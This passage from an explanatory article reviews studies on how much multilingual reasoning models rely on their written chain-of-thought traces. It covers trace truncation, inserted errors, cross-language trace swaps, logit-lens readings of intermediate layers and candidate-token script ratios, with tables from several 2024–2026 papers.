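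These explanations can overlap. A model might represent "twelve apples" in an English-like form, write it in Korean, and still need the written Korean for the next step. So experimenters change the text to see whether the answer depends on it, and separately examine the model's internal state to see what form the steps take there.

Both kinds of test need an English baseline. According to *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), when Lanham and colleagues introduced many of these tests in 2023, answers often stayed the same after heavy changes to the trace, especially in larger models. If a Korean trace has little effect on the answer, the same may be true of the model's English traces.

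### Cutting the trace

The simplest test is to remove the end of the trace and ask for the answer. If the model still answers 7 after seeing only "3 × 4 = 12", it didn't need the rest of the text.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran this test in 11 languages on three sizes of Distilled-R1. They used MGSM and the harder AIME problems, with a forced opening to keep each trace in the language of the problem. The procedure has four steps:

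1. Let the model write its full trace and split it into sentences.
2. Keep only the first part, from 0% to 100% of the sentences, in steps of 10% for MGSM and 5% for AIME.
3. Add a closing think tag and a few words that prompt the model for a number.
4. Check whether the number is correct and whether the correct answer already appears in the part that was kept.

The last check matters because a model that has already written "7 are left" can simply copy the 7. Liu and colleagues are interested in latent reasoning, meaning computation that leads to the answer without appearing in the text. Their latent reasoning score therefore counts only the correct answers that come before the text contains them:

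latent reasoning score = average over all cuts of (share correct × share of those whose text does not yet contain the answer)

If the model gets 60% of problems right when its trace is cut in half, and a fifth of those half-traces already contain the answer, that cut contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Here are some of the results for Distilled-R1-32B on MGSM. The last column, which Liu and colleagues don't report, divides the second figure by the first.

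| Language | Correct, averaged over all cuts | Latent reasoning score | Share of correct answers that came before the text contained them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

In English, French and Chinese, the model solved about a fifth of the problems with no trace. So the model often doesn't need a fluent trace to solve easy problems, whether the trace is in English or another language.

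Liu and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that latent reasoning is weaker in Swahili and Telugu, and that the model depends more on the full text in those languages. The first conclusion is fair, but the last column gives little support to the second. When the model got a Swahili problem right, it was at least as likely as in English to do so before the answer appeared. Much of the gap in the score arises because the model gets fewer Swahili problems right overall.

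Difficulty makes a much bigger difference than language. On AIME, the same model's latent reasoning score was 0.06 in English and no higher than 0.04 in any other language. A model that can do school arithmetic without relying on the written reasoning seems to need it for competition problems. An evaluator who tested only the apple problem would underestimate how much the text matters on hard ones.

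### What an unchanged answer means after a cut

If a model gives the same answer after part of its reasoning is cut, it didn't need the missing text, but it may have remembered the answer instead of working it out. To check this, Liu and colleagues took the problems each model had solved without a trace and changed one number in each to make the old answer wrong. Distilled-R1-32B, again answering without a trace, gave the old answer to 32% of the edited problems in English, 37% in Swahili and 47% in Japanese. About a tenth of the edits mistakenly left the answer unchanged, so these figures somewhat overstate recall. Even so, recall could account for a sizeable part of what looks like latent reasoning, and possibly more of it in Japanese than in English.

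A low latent reasoning score is ambiguous too. Nemotron-32B, which was trained differently from the same base model, scored only 0.11 on English MGSM problems, even though it answered correctly at most of the points where its trace was cut. The score was low because the model often wrote the right answer in the first fifth of its trace. Most of the text after that may have been unnecessary.

If the answer changes after a cut, the missing text may have been needed, or the cut itself may have confused the model. Models are trained mostly on traces that reach a conclusion, so a closing tag in the middle of a calculation is unfamiliar input. Koh and colleagues found that some models continue reasoning after an inserted tag, where the answer should be. Liu and colleagues prompted directly for a number, which leaves less room for this. It also helps to include a cut at 100%, which adds the tag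 and the prompt without removing any text, so that any drop in accuracy there can be attributed to the procedure.

Cutting the text removes both its content and the extra computation that comes with more tokens. To separate these effects, an experimenter can replace the removed text with dots. If the model does as well with dots as with the Korean sentences, and better than with nothing, the sentences were acting as filler. If it does equally well in all three cases, it needed neither the content nor the extra tokens.

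### Inserting an error

Cutting the text shows whether the model can answer without it, while inserting an error shows whether the model uses the text when it is present. In the apple example, the experimenter changes the final "7개가 남습니다" to "9개가 남습니다" and asks for the answer. If the model answers 9, it took the number from the text.

Zhao and colleagues ran this test on MGSM in 11 languages, again with forced openings. They changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model's answer matched the wrong number. The averages for the other ten languages are calculated from their per-language results.

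| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Range of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-7B | 56% | 59% | 46–71% |
| Distilled-R1-14B | 26% | 53% | 28–63% |
| Distilled-R1-32B | 12% | 53% | 40–61% |
| Distilled-R1-70B (based on Llama) | 24% | 37% | 7–56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 6% | 2–20% |

For the larger Distilled-R1 models, errors in target-language text mattered more than errors in English text. They should have mattered less if the target-language text were just a translation of reasoning done elsewhere. As the Qwen-based models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, they largely stopped copying the wrong number in English but still copied it about half the time in the other languages.

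The larger model's ability to solve the problem internally in English, without the text, doesn't seem to explain this result. The cutting test on the same model and benchmark gave almost the same latent reasoning score for German (0.51) as for English (0.53), yet the model copied the wrong number in 43% of German cases and 12% of English ones. Evidently, a model that can find the answer without the text sometimes still relies on the text. It may be better at detecting a contradiction in English, though neither study tested that.

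Zhao and colleagues also removed the first, middle or last third of each trace. When they removed the last third, Distilled-R1-32B lost 27% of its correct answers in English and between 16% and 43% in the other languages, excluding Telugu. When they inserted the error instead, it lost 16% in English but between 63% and 75% in the same other languages. The model could often do without the last third in all these languages, but outside English it tended to repeat a wrong conclusion placed in the text.

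This limits what the error test can show. If the model copies a 9 from the last sentence, that proves it used the stated result, but not that it did the calculation in the earlier Korean sentences. The experimenter could test that by changing the 12 to 13, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. Without the deletion, the trace would still contain the correct 7.

An unchanged answer has several possible explanations here as well. The model may have ignored the text, corrected the error, or found the right answer elsewhere in the trace. Qwen3-32B almost never copied the wrong number. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the problems were in its training data. Yet it lost 86% of its correct English answers when they removed the last third of the trace, and a model that simply remembered the answers should have lost fewer. Perhaps its traces state the answer several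 times near the end, so that altering one sentence has little effect, or perhaps the cut itself disrupted the model. Reading some of the traces would help to decide between these explanations.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the last third of the Telugu traces, Distilled-R1-32B's accuracy rose from about 18% to about 40%. The removed text had clearly affected the answers, but it had made them less accurate, so a trace can carry the reasoning and still lead to more wrong answers.

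Low initial accuracy also hides how much a model relies on the text. Distilled-R1-7B solved only about 5% of the Swahili problems before the error, so its accuracy could fall by at most about 5 points. It fell by 3 points in Swahili and 74 in English, but the model lost 58% of its previously correct answers in Swahili and 87% in English. Comparisons should use the share of previously correct answers that change, preferably on problems the model solves in both languages.

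### Knowledge questions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a model usually has to work out the answer. On questions of fact, it may be able to recall the answer, which then depends less on the text it writes. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, compared the two kinds of question in eight languages, using four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that explain their answers but don't write long reasoning traces. In one test, another model replaced one word of the explanation with its opposite, such as changing "from" to "to".

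On knowledge questions, the mistake noticeably lowered the probability of the model's answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba ones. Among knowledge questions with valid responses in both languages, it changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40, with no overall trend across the eight languages. Resck and colleagues propose that models rely on the text when they can't recall the answer, which happens more often in languages with little training data.

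The lack of a trend on reasoning questions is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model copied errors about equally often in English and other languages. They found a gap only in larger models, which Resck and colleagues didn't test.

The Yoruba figure may not be typical, because the models gave a valid explanation and answer to only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. The editing was also less precise in some languages. Each edit was supposed to change just one word, but only 67% did in English and about half in Bengali and Swahili, so models in those languages sometimes faced a bigger change. When Resck and colleagues kept only the single-word edits, reliance on the text still rose as training data became scarcer, but less steeply.

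Asking another model to judge whether a trace supports its answer can't replace these tests, because the judge can assess only whether the text looks like a good argument for the answer. The tidy Korean solution to the apple problem would pass even if the model's answer didn't depend on it at all. The same limit applies to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Yazdani et al., 2026), which used such a judge in a study that included Persian and found that the language of the prompt mattered less than the dataset and the type of model.

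### Replacing the trace with one from another language

In a trace swap, the experimenter gives the model a question in one language and a trace it wrote for the same question in another, then asks for the answer. Zhao and colleagues did this with Distilled-R1-14B on MGSM. On Telugu problems, the model got about 28% right with its Telugu traces and 87% with its Chinese ones, almost the same as the roughly 88% it got on Chinese problems with Chinese traces. Its accuracy on Chinese problems fell to about 40% when it had to use Telugu traces.

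The answer depends on the trace, and the model gets Telugu problems wrong mostly because the traces it writes for them are poor. It can interpret the questions well enough to use a good trace. However, the Chinese traces usually contain the answer, so the model could have copied the final number without using the steps. Cutting each trace just before the answer first appears, before swapping it, would prevent this.

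The language of the question still has some influence. With Swahili traces, the model got 33% right when the question was in English and 26% when it was in Swahili. The language of the trace also affects accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to put the Swahili and Telugu traces into English, the model was usually more accurate with the translations than with the originals. The content was nominally the same, so the model seems to be better at using reasoning in English, even when it first wrote that reasoning in Swahili. Some of the gain may also come from Google Translate tidying up clumsy sentences.

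If a swap doesn't change the answer, both traces may have given the model the same information, or the model may have used neither. An experimenter can tell these apart by adding a third condition with a trace from a different problem, since a model that ignores the trace will still answer correctly.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) provide another kind of evidence against the filler explanation in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. They gave models logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the models wrote their traces. On Hindi puzzles, restricting the trace to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model, and restricting it to Hindi's own script gave the worst results. If the traces only gave the models more computation time, their script shouldn't matter this much. Blocking tokens can lower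 accuracy by forcing a model into unlikely continuations, but that can't explain why restricting the trace to Latin script helped.

### Reading the intermediate layers

These interventions don't show how the model represents its steps. Researchers often study that with the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers as if they were its final layer.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. The state after each layer is a long list of numbers, and only the last state normally becomes a prediction. The model multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Because the states have the same length in every layer, the same multiplication works on earlier ones:

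- normal output: probabilities = softmax(U × state after the last layer)
- logit lens: probabilities = softmax(U × state after an earlier layer)

U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English. They chose prompts with one obvious next word. For example, after four French words with Chinese translations, the prompt gave "fleur" ("flower") and left the Chinese blank for the model to fill in with 花. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the translations into Chinese went through three phases:

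- In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave no clear prediction in either language.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

This result is a main source of the claim that models "think in English". *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) extended it to several newer models, reporting that they make decisions about meaning in a form closer to English than to the language of the prompt. How far this holds depends on the part of speech and the model. Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual of the models, passed through English the most, and Aya-23-35B, which had more multilingual training, did so the least.

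### Whether "close to English" means English

Wendler and colleagues think Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that lie nearer to English words because the model has seen so much English. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back. The lens can only show a state as a token from the vocabulary, so a language-neutral concept of a flower will still come out as "flower" if that is the nearest word.

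They support this by measuring how closely a state aligns with the vectors for output tokens. The alignment stayed at around 20% of the level for an ordinary token until about layer 70, then rose to 30% at the end. Much of the state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that are mostly unrelated to the next word, and the lens can't decode them. Those directions could hold the target language, the context or an intermediate result such as the 12 in the apple problem. The lens was also tested here on one next word at a time, not on a solution of several thousand tokens.

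The lens is also correlational. It shows that the English word is readable at layer 50, but not that the model uses it. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* intervenes by adding steering vectors to the model's internal state. These are patterns of numbers that push the model towards a topic. Vectors derived from English text worked better than others, even when the prompt and output were in another language. This is good evidence that something English-like affects the output. But it would also happen if the model had one shared representation of each topic and English text gave the cleanest estimate of it.

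This debate has limited importance for someone using a Korean trace, because it doesn't settle whether the model needs the Korean text. Even if the internal code were entirely English, the model might still depend on the Korean text to store its intermediate results, and a language-neutral code wouldn't make the text any more necessary.

### The lens on reasoning models

Later studies have applied the lens to models that write long traces. Wang and colleagues recorded the script of the most probable token at each layer while a 70-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 model worked on Hindi puzzles. Latin script dominated until the final layers, where Hindi's script appeared. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its traces. The correlation between its internal and written shares across difficulty levels ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi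 in three models.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that mixed-language traces reflect the model's internal preferences. They may be right, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. There were only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate. The model was also free to switch languages within a trace. A model about to write an English word will normally have Latin script in its later layers, so some of the agreement is automatic. A stricter test would use traces written entirely in Hindi.

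Jinnai compared CAT-Thinking, such a model for Japanese, with Swallow, the model it was trained from. On graduate-level science questions in English, the balance between English and non-English tokens was similar in both models until the last few layers, where CAT-Thinking moved away from English and Swallow moved towards it. Jinnai suggests that the change to Japanese is more than a surface effect, partly because CAT-Thinking's individual tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on. But the layer-by-layer balance is at least as consistent with a late switch of output language.

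The plots also cover only the first token after the think tag. On these questions, 99.6% of CAT-Thinking's traces opened with its stock question about permission, so the plots mostly show how the model begins a set phrase. They don't show which language it uses to work through the chemistry or physics that follows. The analysis also couldn't separate Japanese tokens from Chinese ones, so it can't confirm on its own that the shift was towards Japanese. Jinnai describes the lens results as suggestive rather than causal.

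Liu and colleagues instead used the lens to track how high the correct answer ranked at each layer. For a given model, the curves had nearly the same shape in all 11 languages. They also compared the model's internal states on each problem with its states on the English version. German states were close to the English ones whether or not the model's answer was right, Thai states were closer when it was right, and Swahili states were less close either way. Liu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an English-centred pathway. But the matching curves show only that the answer emerges at similar depths, which could also happen in a pathway that isn't centred on any language. The Swahili result also limits the claim, since it suggests that the model's internal processing is less English-like in Swahili than in German.

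If a Hindi trace were a translation of the solution the model would have written in English, it should match the English trace about as well as two English traces match each other. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the steps in pairs of solutions from six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, where both solutions reached the correct answer. In every case they tested, solutions to two English paraphrases of a question agreed more with each other than an English solution did with its counterparts in other languages. This is evidence against one fixed English solution behind every trace. The model could still reach a different solution in Hindi but represent it in an English-like form, and Sun and colleagues make no claim about internal computation.

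### The candidates the model did not write

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a token count includes only the token that was picked. Suppose two models both write "따라서" ("therefore"). One gave it a probability of 99%, while the other gave it 51% and gave the English "So" 49%. If the software always picks the most likely token, both traces are fully Korean, but the second model was very close to switching to English.

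He and colleagues looked at these alternatives as well as the written tokens. They fed text to Qwen3 models one token at a time and recorded the script of the 30 most likely candidates at each position. Then they calculated the target-script ratio, the share of target-script tokens among those in either the target or Latin script. They measured the ratio before and after fine-tuning with SOLAR, a method that also trains the model to keep its candidates for a non-English trace close in meaning to those for the English version. The table covers Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Telugu.

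| Model | Written tokens | 30 likeliest candidates | Candidates in Telugu only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, released | 98.81% | 78.55% | 65.37% |
| Qwen3-4B, after SOLAR | 98.13% | 87.51% | 98.37% |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 27.43% | 38.05% | 11.97% |
| Qwen3-8B, after SOLAR | 98.16% | 87.84% | 98.99% |

In the larger model, the ratio among the candidates rose from 38% to 88%, and the written text changed similarly, so a token count would have detected the shift. Ordinary fine-tuning without the extra objective raised the candidates' ratio almost as far, to 87.41%. In the smaller model, the written tokens hardly changed, so a token count would have missed the change among the candidates. In Telugu, Latin script made up about a third of the script-bearing candidates before SOLAR and almost disappeared afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning left the Telugu share where it was, at 65.21%.

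Most of these Latin candidates were unlikely. When He and colleagues counted only the top candidates that together had 90% of the probability, the released Qwen3-4B was already at 95.5%, and SOLAR raised it to 97.7%. The top-30 figure gives equal weight to candidates with probabilities of 40% and 0.01%, so it exaggerates how close the model was to writing English. Adding up the probability of the English candidates at each position would be a better measure, and anyone running an open-weight model can save the probabilities needed to do this.

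The same experiment bears on the debate about internal English. SOLAR uses English as its anchor, and it made the final-layer states for the same problem much more alike across languages. In Qwen3-8B, their average similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.76, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Over the same training, the model's traces for these four languages went from mostly English to almost no English. Similarity to English inside a model is therefore a poor guide to the language it will write in.
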